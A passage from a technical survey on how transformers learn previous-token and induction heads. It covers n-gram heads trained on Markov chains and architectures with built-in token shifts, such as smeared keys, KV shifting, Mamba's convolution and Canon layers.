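The simplest experiments leave out the induction task and train one attention layer to copy the token before the last one. In *Sparse attention 2* (2026), Liu found that a model could learn this task with a two-token context, even without position embeddings to distinguish the two positions. Its query and key matrices became roughly the negatives of each other, and its token vectors spread out in a circle. This gave each token the lowest possible score with itself, so most of the attention went to the other token.

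A model that only avoids the current token in a context of C tokens must guess among the other C − 1. GPT-2's early previous-token heads avoid the current token in the same way, and Liu's experiment suggests that this half of their mechanism is easy to learn.

In *Sparse attention 4* (2026), Liu added position embeddings and used a context of four tokens, a vocabulary of 30 and two-dimensional vectors. During training, the position vector of the second-to-last token moved in one direction and the other three position vectors moved in the opposite direction. The learned attention matrix gives a negative score to pairs of positions on the same side and a positive score to pairs on opposite sides. The last position therefore attends mainly to the one before it.

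This solution works because only the last position has to make a prediction. If every position had to attend to its predecessor, the sides would have to alternate along the text, and position 4 would attend equally to positions 3 and 1. A general previous-token head needs more than one direction, as in other encodings, which use pairs of fast and slow waves.

Even for the last position, the model solved the task only approximately. Larger vocabularies and longer contexts made the task harder, and more dimensions made it easier. Training was faster with a learning rate of 0.1 than with 0.01 for 30 tokens, but slower for 100. At the higher rate, positional separation still developed, but the token vectors kept changing places and the model made confident mistakes. A model can therefore score poorly on a copying task because its tokens are badly separated, even if it attends to the right place.

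### Assumptions and evidence from real language models

Most of the proofs rely on the same simplifications. Each model has a single first-layer head and no non-linear MLPs, and training uses an average over all possible sequences instead of a finite sample. The models also keep token and position information separate, or use vectors that hardly overlap. The table shows the main differences.

| Analysis | Data | Position information | When the first layer learns |
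|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Trigger tokens | Random vector for each position | Last, fixed in the proof and similar in experiments |
| Nichani and colleagues | Tokens with parents | Separate dimension for each position | First, fixed in advance |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads* | Items and labels | Related vectors within each pair | Last, derived |
| Wang, E and colleagues | Random numbers | Learned distance penalty | First, fixed in advance |

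Allowing only one head in the first layer removes competition between heads. With several heads, training has to determine which head takes which role, and Nichani and colleagues leave open the proof of how this happens. These theories therefore do not explain why GPT-2 small has one very precise previous-token head and many weaker ones. Bietti and colleagues expect the same mechanism to appear in different heads in different training runs, as Fittschen and colleagues found in language models.

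The best-supported prediction about timing is that models learn common short sequences before induction. Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads form abruptly in language models, as the loss drops sharply. Wang, E and colleagues trained transformers on natural language to test their account of this transition.

There is less evidence that previous-token attention forms last. In the two-layer language model that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues studied, both previous-token heads had a different role earlier in training. This is consistent with previous-token attention forming late, but it does not show whether the matching part of the induction circuit was already in place. A direct test would be to save copies of a language model at many points in training and supply exact previous-token attention in the first layer of each copy. If induction then worked in copies saved before the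 model's own previous-token heads had formed, the second layer would have learned its part first.

The lookup table predicted by Bietti and colleagues resembles the weights that small synthetic models learn, but it does not match how GPT-2's heads find the preceding token. First-layer heads in Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B are closer to the relative version, because they use one rule for all positions. The chi-squared argument could be tested on real text by measuring the dependence between tokens at each distance, then checking whether models trained on texts that differ in this dependence develop different offsets. Simulations of the simplified model support the quadratic growth in learning time, but natural text has no exact equivalent of N, the number of item–label pairs.

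## Experiments on heads that combine several preceding tokens

An ordinary induction head matches only one token, which is often not enough to predict the next one. Many different words may have followed "the" in a text, for example, and the words before "the" help to choose among them. An n-gram head attends to a token only if several tokens before it match the most recent ones, so it needs earlier heads to supply more than the identity of the preceding token. Small transformers readily learn n-gram heads from artificial sequences, but there is much less evidence of them in large language models.

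### Prediction by counting

Suppose a text uses only two tokens and reads a b b a b b a a b. A model can predict the next token using counts from the earlier text, and its estimate depends on how many of the most recent tokens it takes into account.

| History used | Cases in the text | Cases with b | Estimate for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 5/9 |
| Last token (b) | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Last two tokens (a b) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

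These are single-token, two-token and three-token statistics, because they count single tokens, pairs and triples. In general, the estimate for token x from the last k tokens is

p̂(x) = (times x followed these k tokens) / (times any token followed them)

Researchers study this ability with random Markov chains of order k, in which the probabilities for each token depend on the k tokens before it. These probabilities change from one sequence to the next, as in Nichani and colleagues' task.

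### One head for each offset

A two-layer transformer can compute the estimate with k heads in the first layer, at offsets 1 to k, as Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, show. After the first layer, each position holds its own token and the k tokens before it. A second-layer head at the last position T then compares the text's last k tokens with the k tokens before each position j:

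s(T, j) = β · Σᵣ [x_{T−r+1} = x_{j−r}], summing over r from 1 to k

Each bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and β sets how strongly matches affect attention. With k = 1, this is the ordinary induction circuit. With k = 2, the example gives:

| Position | Token | Two tokens before it | Matches with "a b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | b | a b | 2 |
| 4 | a | b b | 1 |
| 5 | b | b a | 0 |
| 6 | b | a b | 2 |
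| 7 | a | b b | 1 |
| 8 | a | b a | 0 |
| 9 | b | a a | 1 |

If β is large, the head divides its attention between positions 3 and 6, which both hold b, so the estimate is 1. Without the offset-2 head, positions 3, 4, 6 and 7 match equally well, and the estimate falls to 1/2.

### Fewer heads and more layers

Models can also combine several preceding tokens using one head per layer. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction in which the first layer combines each token with the one before it. The second layer attends two positions back, which adds another pair, and the third attends four back, so each layer doubles the number of tokens each position represents.

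Collecting the k + 1 tokens takes ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ layers, and matching them takes one more. Rajaraman and colleagues give ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ as the total, which seems to leave out the matching layer. Their total would be one layer for k = 1, although their own construction for that case has two, and three layers for k = 7, which their lower bound rules out. The lower bound applies to attention-only models whose earlier heads attend only by position.

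With layer normalisation and MLPs, three layers with one head each are enough for any k. The first head attends to the last k tokens at once, with weights that double at each step back. For k = 2 and the history "a b", the weights are 4 for "a" and 2 for "b", before division by the total. Every whole number has only one binary form, so these weights encode exactly where each token occurred.

Comparing such records by dot product would fail without normalisation. The record for "a b" is (4, 2), which scores 20 with itself but 24 with (6, 0), the record for "a a". When both are scaled to length one, the scores are 1 and 0.89, so the true match scores higher. The second layer copies each record one position forward, and the third compares them.

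| Type of model | Layers | Heads in each earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 2 | k |
| Attention-only | ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ + 1 | 1 |
| With layer normalisation and MLPs | 3 | 1 |

The three-layer design needs numerical precision that grows with k. In this design, a head can pass on an exact history without attending sharply to any one position, so a survey of attention patterns would probably class it as diffuse.

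### Plateaus during training

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on order-1 Markov chains with two or three possible tokens. The models first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then used single-token counts. After a long plateau, they switched quickly to two-token statistics. By then, the two layers formed an induction circuit.

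Learning to predict from single-token counts may delay a model in learning the better solution, which uses two-token statistics. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which single-token counts were uninformative, the models learned two-token statistics faster and without the long plateau. This held even when the models were tested on the original chains.

Just before the transition, the first layer also favoured other odd offsets, such as three tokens back, although only the preceding token is useful. The training signal has the same pattern for the equal mix of two-state chains described in the previous section. It is positive at offsets of one and three tokens back, and zero at two. A head with an offset of three in a partly trained model may therefore be a by-product of learning to attend one token back.

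On order-2 Markov chains, models with three heads per layer went through four stages and ended up predicting from three-token statistics. Models with one head per layer never did better than predictions from two-token statistics. Rajaraman and colleagues, however, found that with long enough training, single-head models with two layers learned chains up to order 4, and those with three layers learned chains of order 8, the highest tested.

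Rajaraman and colleagues used standard transformers with MLPs and layer normalisation. Their lower bound rules out matching four tokens with a two-layer attention-only model that has one head per layer, but it does not rule out matching two, where Edelman and colleagues' models got stuck. Those models may have needed longer training, or the lack of MLPs and layer normalisation may have made the solution harder to find.

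### Why training pauses

Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus by showing that the gradient almost vanishes at solutions that use too short a history. The gradient for a weight θ is the average of

(predicted probabilities − true probabilities) · (change in log predictions per unit of θ)

Suppose b has a true probability of 0.9 after "a b" and 0.1 after "b b", and both histories are equally common. A model that matches only the last token predicts 0.5 in both cases, so its errors are −0.4 and +0.4. A small change to any one weight affects both predictions equally, so the two errors cancel in the gradient. To tell the cases apart, a first-layer head must bring in the older token and the second layer must read it, and neither change helps without the other.

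Varre and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer model with two first-layer heads on order-2 chains. At first, both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. At the next loss plateau, both attended to the previous token. One of them, which was redundant, then switched to the token two positions back, as the task required, and the loss fell again.

The theorem assumes very long texts and very large weights, but the experiment used texts of 32 tokens and a vocabulary of five, so each of the 25 possible pairs occurred only about once per text. The theorem also doesn't explain why both heads attended to the preceding token first. Varre and colleagues note that older tokens are just as important in their data, and that solutions matching only an older token can be near-stationary too.

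### A training proof for several parents

Nichani and colleagues proved that a first-layer head can learn to attend to a token's single parent. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) extended this result to tokens with several parents. Their model has one first-layer head for each offset in a window. An MLP selects a set of these offsets, and the second layer attends to positions where the tokens at all the selected offsets match.

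Training selects the set S with the highest value of a modified χ² dependence. If all combinations of tokens are equally common, its logarithm is

log χ²(S) − |S| log d

Here χ²(S) measures how informative the tokens at the offsets in S are about the next token, |S| is the number of offsets, and d is the size of the vocabulary. The second term penalizes longer histories, which match less often. With two possible tokens, a pair of offsets scores higher than the best single offset only if its χ² is more than twice as large. A model may therefore ignore a true parent that adds too little information.

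In the proof, training proceeds in three stages, starting with the MLP, then the first-layer heads, and finally the strength of the second layer's attention. Chen and colleagues expect the same order when all the parts train together, because their convergence speeds range from exponentially fast to logarithmically slow. Their experiments with joint training reached similar solutions.

The proof also relies heavily on each head starting with a preference for its own offset. Chen and colleagues describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads, but for a model with three heads, their condition implies that each head already gives its own offset at least 98.9% of its attention. The proof shows which offsets training selects and how the heads become sharper, but not how heads that start out alike come to take different offsets, as they did in Varre and colleagues' experiment.

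### Partial matches and the start marker

An estimate of 1 from two matching cases is overconfident, and a history that has never occurred gives no estimate. Classical language models deal with this by smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count or mixes in estimates from shorter histories. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that the two-layer circuit can do both kinds of smoothing.

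If β is moderate, positions that match only part of the history also receive some attention. With mⱼ for the number of matches at position j, the estimate is

p̂(x) = Σⱼ exp(β mⱼ) [xⱼ = x] / Σⱼ exp(β mⱼ)

In the example above, the estimate for b is 0.57 at β = 0, where all seven positions count equally. It rises to 0.74 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3, and approaches 1 as β grows. If the full history has never occurred, the partial matches determine the prediction.

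A start marker provides the other kind of smoothing. If the marker has a suitable fixed score and its value vector is spread evenly over the vocabulary, attending to it adds the same constant to every count. Adding one to each count changes the example's estimate from 2/2 to 3/4, which is the best prediction if all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand. Half of the head's attention then goes to the start marker. This might look like unused attention in a trained language model, but here it corrects an estimate that would otherwise be too extreme.

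Trained models used both methods. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on order-2 chains with five possible tokens, in which histories with the same last token tended to have similar continuations. One first-layer head learned to attend one token back and another two tokens back, while the second layer attended to both full and partial matches. In simplified versions of the model, a match on the more recent token counted for more than a match on the older one.

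A version with only the weights for these two matches trainable predicted as well as the fully trained models. The constructed circuit therefore accounts for nearly all of the trained models' performance on this task. But the experiments fixed the start marker's vector at the evenly spread value, so they do not show that a model would learn it.

### N-gram heads in models of artificial languages

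Random Markov chains are designed to be predictable by counting, but *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a task with other possible solutions. Each artificial language comes from a random automaton, which moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The model reads 10 to 20 strings from one language and has to predict their symbols. It could do this by inferring the automaton or by using n-gram counts.

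In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, Akyürek and colleagues found two previous-token heads in successive early layers. A later head attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. It did not attend more to symbols that came from the same hidden state, which it might have done if the model had inferred the automaton.

This model had only one head per layer, so unlike D'Angelo and colleagues' model, it could not use separate heads in the same layer to attend one and two tokens back. Instead, it used two previous-token heads in series, as Elhage and colleagues had suggested models might.

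The model's predictions are further evidence that it uses counts, which the attention patterns alone do not prove. Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a three-token count model, 0.31 from those of an algorithm for inferring the automaton, and only 0.16 from those of a small network that had learned to combine counts of different lengths. A two-layer transformer's predictions were closer to two-token than to three-token statistics.

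### Hard-wired n-gram heads

Akyürek and colleagues then built n-gram heads into models. These heads have a fixed attention pattern that attends equally to every token that followed an earlier match of the last n tokens. Only the transformation of what they retrieve is trainable.

They added these heads to RetNet and GLA, two architectures that compress earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of attending to each token separately. The table shows the total variation distance from the correct probabilities after training on 2,500 artificial-language examples.

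| Hard-wired heads | RetNet | GLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.392 | 0.624 |
| Match one token | 0.310 | 0.302 |
| Match one and two | 0.229 | 0.211 |
| Match one, two and three | 0.217 | 0.207 |

An unmodified transformer scored 0.203, so the additions closed most of the gap. With all three heads, both models chose a valid next symbol in about 94% to 95% of cases, compared with 92.6% for the transformer.

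The heads also improved language modeling on ordinary text. Akyürek and colleagues trained language models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens, replacing two normal layers with groups of n-gram heads and MLPs of the same total size. The table gives perplexity on new text.

| Model | Original | With n-gram heads | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |
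| Llama-style transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |

Longer matches accounted for most of the gain in GLA. Heads that matched only one token lowered GLA's perplexity by 0.11, while a mixture of heads that matched one, two and three tokens lowered it by 0.41.

The transformer improved most, although it is the only one of the three models that can easily learn such heads itself. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that models of this size do not learn the operation well from text. The models were trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, so longer training might reduce the advantage of building the heads in. The same may be true of other built-in local operations, such as short convolutions.

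### Evidence from pretrained language models

The evidence for n-gram heads in large pretrained models is slight. The most direct study, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025), tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on sequences in which the same random tokens recur in several fixed orders. For example, if "a b c" and "c b a" both recur, the token before b determines the token after it.

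Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the correct order, while those in earlier layers attended to all successors of the current token. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance, but removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Saanum and colleagues reproduced their results in four other models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families.

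An ablation in the 1.5-billion-parameter model links this ability to head 13.4, a previous-token head. After Saanum and colleagues removed it, induction head 14.3 still attended mostly to successors of the current token but almost completely lost its preference for the right one. They suggest that head 13.4 passes on a longer history built up by chains of one-step heads. Other heads presumably still supplied the identity of the preceding token, since head 14.3 could not have found the successors without it. Another head in the model, 14.8, attends to several preceding tokens at once.

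These results show that induction heads can use context, but they don't show how many tokens the heads match. In one natural-language test, the text mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then ends "After seeing the Alamo, I realized how much I liked San". Head 19.3 attends more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco". Matching the last two tokens cannot explain the difference, because "liked San" doesn't appear earlier in the text. The head must be using the meaning of the passage or a more distant cue.

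The evidence of matching by length is clearer in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, where the features of induction head 5.1 respond to longer matches than those of head 5.5. Kissane and colleagues confirmed this difference without using sparse autoencoders. As the repeated passage became longer, head 5.1's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token rose sharply, while head 5.5's stayed about the same. The two heads' attention differed in the same way in a random sample of training text.

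Redwood's two-layer model also gives some support, since its induction heads used information from the last three tokens. In larger models, replacing one earlier token at a time, with the rest of the passage unchanged, would show how far back the match extends.

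## Architectures that build the previous-token operation in

Hard-wired n-gram heads perform a complete induction operation. Simpler designs build in only the step that a previous-token head performs, by mixing each token's vectors with those of the token before it. If ordinary models use layers or training time to learn this step, models with a built-in shift should need fewer layers or learn faster. Small models with the shift do both, and versions of it have also improved language models with up to 19 billion parameters. These gains show that mixing neighbouring tokens is useful and that ordinary transformers learn it slowly. The studies did not count previous-token heads afterwards, so they do not show that the shift replaces them.

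### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues made one of the smallest possible changes. In their smeared-key models, each head mixes every key with the key before it:

k̂ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own number α, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a weight between 0 and 1. The first token's key and all the values stay the same.

In a text of the form A B … A, the key at B contains no information about A in an ordinary one-layer model, but smearing mixes A's key into it. Let s = σ(α), and suppose the later A's query scores m with A's key and zero with all other keys.

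| Position | Score from the later A |
|---|---|
| B | (1 − s)m |
| Earlier A | sm |
| Later A itself | sm |
| All others | 0 |

If m = 10 and 100 positions are visible, a head with s = 0.1 gives B about 99% of its attention. The value at B still comes from B alone, so the head copies B, and a single layer forms an induction head. With s = 0.5, B gets only 27%, the same as each copy of A.

A smeared head has to keep s small because it applies the same key weights to the current and previous tokens. In the two-layer circuit, the previous-token head's OV circuit transforms A before adding it at B, so the induction head can distinguish "A came before this token" from "this token is A". A smeared head can separate the two cases only by how much of A's key each position contains.

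Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Ordinary one-layer models never made this jump, but one-layer models with smeared keys did develop in-context learning, and deeper models with smeared keys developed it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues consider this medium-strength evidence about small models and weak evidence about large ones, which may also use other mechanisms.

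The earlier start in deeper models fits better with theories in which previous-token attention forms last than with the proof in *How Transformers Get Rich*, which assumes that ordinary models have good previous-token attention long before induction. If they did, building it in would save little time. But smearing also removes the need to coordinate two layers, which could speed up learning by itself.

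### Shifting keys and values

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, apply the same idea to values as well:

k̂ⱼ = α₁ kⱼ + α₂ kⱼ₋₁

v̂ⱼ = β₁ vⱼ + β₂ vⱼ₋₁

This adds four learned numbers for each set of keys and values. Each pair of weights initially sums to one, but training can move the weights to any value, including negative ones. With α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, position j combines the preceding token's key with its own value, which is what an induction head needs. Swapping the α and β settings gives a head that finds a token and retrieves the one before it.

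Xu and colleagues prove that one such layer can exactly implement an idealised induction head that slightly favours recent matches. For comparison, they adapt the two-layer construction from *How Transformers Get Rich*, which relies on a distance penalty of slope p and so has an error of order exp(−p). That construction also needs vectors twice as wide, because B's residual stream must hold A's identity as well as B's. This compares two particular constructions, so it does not prove that every ordinary transformer needs the extra width.

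The first experiment used random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token always had the same successor. A one-layer standard transformer could not learn the task well. A one-layer model with shifted keys and values learned it perfectly, and much faster than a standard two-layer model. The standard model learned no faster with four layers than with two. When the vectors had only eight dimensions, the two-layer standard model did very poorly.

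The shift made no difference in a second task, in which models memorised about 200 fixed three-token sequences and predicted the third token from the first two. This task also depends on the preceding token, but an ordinary head at the second token can attend to the first. The shift saves a layer only when a token's key must carry information about the token before it.

Xu and colleagues also trained full language models. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks at the end of training.

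| Model | Training tokens | Standard | Shifted keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9B | 500 billion | 36.5 | 38.6 |
| 19B | 200 billion | 38.1 | 38.8 |

Each score comes from a single training run, but the modified models were also ahead at two earlier checkpoints. At 1.5 billion parameters, the shift lowered training loss with each of five random seeds. It also kept training stable at a learning rate of 0.01, where the standard model diverged every time. Part of the benefit may therefore come from easier optimisation in general rather than from induction.

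The ablations suggest that shifting keys and shifting values both help at the same model size. Extending the shift to two or three tokens back did not help further.

### Token shift and short convolutions

RWKV, a recurrent language model, mixes the inputs to a layer instead of its keys and values. Its token shift replaces the vector xₜ at position t with

μ ⊙ xₜ + (1 − μ) ⊙ xₜ₋₁

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors dimension by dimension, so each dimension has its own weight in μ. As Allen-Zhu (2025) notes in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, RWKV does this before the projections in both of its kinds of block.

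A short causal convolution extends the sum to several tokens. With a window of four, it computes

z′ₜ = w₀ ⊙ zₜ + w₁ ⊙ zₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ zₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ zₜ₋₃

In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) traces the use of short convolutions in recent language models to H3, where they were called a "shift-SSM". H3 and its successor Mamba are state-space models, which summarise the text so far in a fixed-size state instead of attending to each token separately. Primer, a modified transformer, has similar convolutions in its attention layers.

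| Design | What it mixes | How it mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Smeared keys | Keys | One weight per head, one token back |
| KV shifting | Keys and values, separately | Four weights per set of keys and values, one token back |
| RWKV token shift | Inputs to each block | One weight per dimension, one token back |
| H3 and Mamba | Vectors projected from the input | Short convolution |
| Primer | Queries, keys and values | Short convolution |

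A convolution always reads the preceding token, whereas a previous-token head has to score that token's position above every other. The convolution's weights stay the same however long the text is, and doubled words such as "had had" cause no errors. But it applies the same operation whatever the tokens are. A convolution alone cannot reproduce the Gemma head that attends to the preceding token only if that token is an apostrophe, so a later component would have to pick out the useful cases.

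### A one-position shift in Mamba's name circuit

Mamba appears to use its convolution for indirect object identification, a task that researchers also used to study GPT-2 small. The model must complete a sentence about two or three people with the right name. A typical prompt introduces three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", so the answer is "Lucas". In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which is right about 96% of the time.

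In a Mamba layer, only the convolution and the state-space component that follows it move information between tokens. To find the layers where this movement matters, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced every layer's convolution inputs with those from an altered sentence, then restored the original inputs one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first, and layer 0 was unnecessary in 82% of the tests.

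At layer 39, the information that stayed in the state came from the token after each name, not from the name itself. Either an earlier layer had moved the names forward, or layer 39's own convolution did. Patching the convolution's weights separately for each distance showed that the result depended on the part that reads one token back, so the convolution itself moves the names. If an earlier layer had moved them, the result would have depended on the part that reads the current token.

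A second intervention changed the vectors that enter the state-space component at the position after a name. Subtracting the average vector for that name and adding the average for another name changed the model's preferred answer as intended more than 95% of the time. This worked well between the first three name positions but much less well between those positions and the two repeated names.

The convolution cannot create this difference between new and repeated names because it reaches only two tokens back. Its weights for the third token back are zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code. An earlier layer must therefore have marked the repeats, as duplicate-token heads do in GPT-2 small.

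In GPT-2 small, induction heads use the same shift, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not know why Mamba moves the names or whether anything like an induction head uses them. Mamba's shift also happens late in the model, whereas most previous-token heads are in the first half of a transformer. When a name had several tokens, the information appeared after the first one, so the shift does not always place a complete name on the following word.

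### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu added short convolutions throughout a transformer and called them Canon layers, after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody at fixed delays. Each layer adds a weighted sum of the current and three preceding vectors to the original:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

A transformer block has four places for them:

| Position | Location | What it mixes |
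|---|---|---|
| A | Before attention | The normalised input to the attention layer |
| B | Inside attention | Queries, keys and values |
| C | Before the MLP | The normalised input to the MLP |
| D | Inside the MLP | The MLP's hidden values, before the activation function |

Using all four adds about 0.5% to the parameters of a model the size of GPT-2 small.

Building in the previous-token operation can save a layer. To copy a sequence of 500 tokens, a one-layer RoPE model needed vectors of at least 128 dimensions, but 16 were enough for a two-layer model or a one-layer model with Canon layers.

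The largest gains came in a synthetic task that tests reasoning depth. The model reads a shuffled list of pairs that form a cycle, each giving one item's successor. It must then name the item k steps after a given one without writing down the intermediate steps. After training with up to eight steps, a 12-layer RoPE model had almost zero accuracy at four steps. With Canon layers, its accuracy at eight steps was above 50%.

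In a harder version, each item's name takes five to seven tokens, so a pair is much longer than the four-token window. The RoPE model failed completely, but with Canon layers it reached high accuracy at 16 steps. Overall, Allen-Zhu reports that Canon layers improved reasoning depth by a factor of two to four. Gains on the other synthetic tasks were smaller, including about 30% for reasoning breadth (following many dependencies at once) and 10% to 15% for factual knowledge stored.

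### Why the gain exceeds one layer

Replacing an early previous-token head would save about one layer, which cannot explain the fourfold gain in reasoning depth from Canon layers. Two other results suggest that Canon layers don't help mainly by joining the pieces of each name near the input. Using them only in the first block recovered a small fraction of the gain. In some tests, models learned one-step questions equally fast with and without Canon layers, but learned questions with two to 16 steps much faster with them.

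In Allen-Zhu's explanation, a model learns one-step questions first, then two-step questions, and so on. To learn the harder questions, it must adjust lower layers and earlier positions to keep information that was unnecessary for the easier ones. Canon layers give the training signal a direct path back to neighbouring tokens in every layer, whereas an attention head provides a useful path only after it has learned where to attend.

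The learning curves fit this explanation but do not test it directly. Measuring the training signal at earlier positions with and without Canon layers would be a more direct test. The claim is also about efficiency, since Allen-Zhu expects that an ordinary RoPE model could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training.

Canon layers gave substantial improvements even when placed only at A, C and D, which leaves the attention layer unchanged. They did much better than convolutions applied only to queries, keys and values without adding back the original vectors, which is roughly Primer's design. Adding back the original vectors made training faster and more stable, but an activation function after the convolution brought no noticeable benefit.

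### Random weights and fixed averages

Canon layers clearly improved on an ordinary transformer even when their weights were random and never trained. The model therefore only has to learn to use a mixture that already contains the neighbouring tokens, rather than learn the shift itself.

The random weights need to differ between dimensions. Allen-Zhu found that a simple sum such as

hₜ + 0.4 hₜ₋₁ + 0.2 hₜ₋₂ + 0.1 hₜ₋₃

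can make a model worse. In this sum, a token contributes the same direction at every distance, and only its strength changes. This is also the limitation of a smeared key. If the weights are random and centred on zero, w₁ ⊙ h is nearly perpendicular to h in a high-dimensional space. Later components can then read a token and its predecessor separately, much as they can after a previous-token head's OV circuit has transformed the copied token.

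Allen-Zhu describes an earlier experiment as a precursor to Canon layers. Its model used attention heads with fixed patterns that averaged the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. On texts generated from artificial grammars, the model outperformed GPT-2 with absolute position embeddings and came close to GPT-2 with RoPE. It kept the value and output matrices of ordinary attention, so different heads could write their averages in different directions.

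### Canon layers with less RoPE

Canon layers improved NoPE models the most. NoPE models scored close to zero on the synthetic tasks without Canon layers, but adding the layers brought them level with RoPE models that also had Canon layers, and slightly ahead on reasoning depth. They remained weaker on long texts from artificial grammars, where distances beyond the convolution's window matter more. Canon layers also helped NoPE models much more than ALiBi did.

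On the synthetic tasks, Canon layers worked best with RoPE applied to a quarter of the dimensions, rather than to all or none of them. Allen-Zhu concludes that Canon layers take over much of RoPE's role in locating nearby tokens. Canon layers in only the first block recovered an even smaller share of the gain in NoPE models than in RoPE models, which suggests that every layer needs local information, not just the earliest ones.

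This fits the finding that Gemma 7B's positional heads rely on RoPE's fastest-rotating planes, since a convolution can supply the same short-range information. But the experiment measured task performance, not attention patterns, so it doesn't show whether a model with reduced RoPE has fewer previous-token heads or forms them in another way.

### Results at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters

The gains on synthetic tasks were hard to detect in ordinary language models at first. Canon layers brought no clear improvement when Allen-Zhu trained RoPE models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Changing only the random seed moved some benchmark scores by several points, which could have hidden a small gain. Canon layers did clearly improve NoPE models at this scale, raising them to about the level of RoPE models.

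Allen-Zhu later trained larger models on 1 to 2 trillion tokens and released the results in 2025. The table compares standard Llama-style models with versions that have Canon layers at all four positions. "Tokens saved" is how much less training the Canon version needed to match the standard model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
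|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3B | 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3B | 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8B | 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

Allen-Zhu ran each model at two learning rates. In every comparison, the worse Canon run had a higher benchmark average than the better standard run. The estimates of tokens saved are less certain. At 8 billion parameters, they range from about 26% to 34% depending on how the curve is smoothed or the target is set, and the range is wider for the smallest models. In a separate test on a 4-billion-parameter model, optimised Canon layers made each training step only 2% to 3% slower.

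The Canon versions also used RoPE on only a quarter of the dimensions, while the standard models used it on all of them, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the gain comes from the convolutions. This matters most for long texts. When the 1.3-billion-parameter models had to recall a stated birth year from among 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, accuracy was 39.8% for the standard model and 93.1% for the Canon version. These prompts can slightly exceed the training length, and reduced RoPE is known to help with longer texts.

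The study also could not confirm the gain in reasoning depth. In one test, the prompt gives three people's birth years, then says which of them shares a birth year with each of three other people. Hardly any model did better than guessing when asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

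Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to three types of recurrent model that already had a built-in convolution. Gated linear attention, which has the simplest memory update of the three, gained the most. It caught up with Gated DeltaNet, which has a more elaborate update, on the benchmark average. Some of Gated DeltaNet's apparent advantage may therefore come from mixing nearby tokens.

Short convolutions have since appeared in much larger transformers. Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, applies them to keys and values, and the 535-billion-parameter Marin model applies them to keys. Both models also apply them to the outputs of attention layers and MLPs.

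### Counting heads after the change

None of these studies reports previous-token scores for its modified models. Allen-Zhu left interpretability out of the main Canon experiments. Xu and colleagues came closest to a count by examining how the 128 sets of keys and values in their trained 2.9-billion-parameter model used the shift.

| | More weight on own key | More weight on preceding key |
|---|---|---|
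| **More weight on own value** | 50 | 17 |
| **More weight on preceding value** | 9 | 52 |

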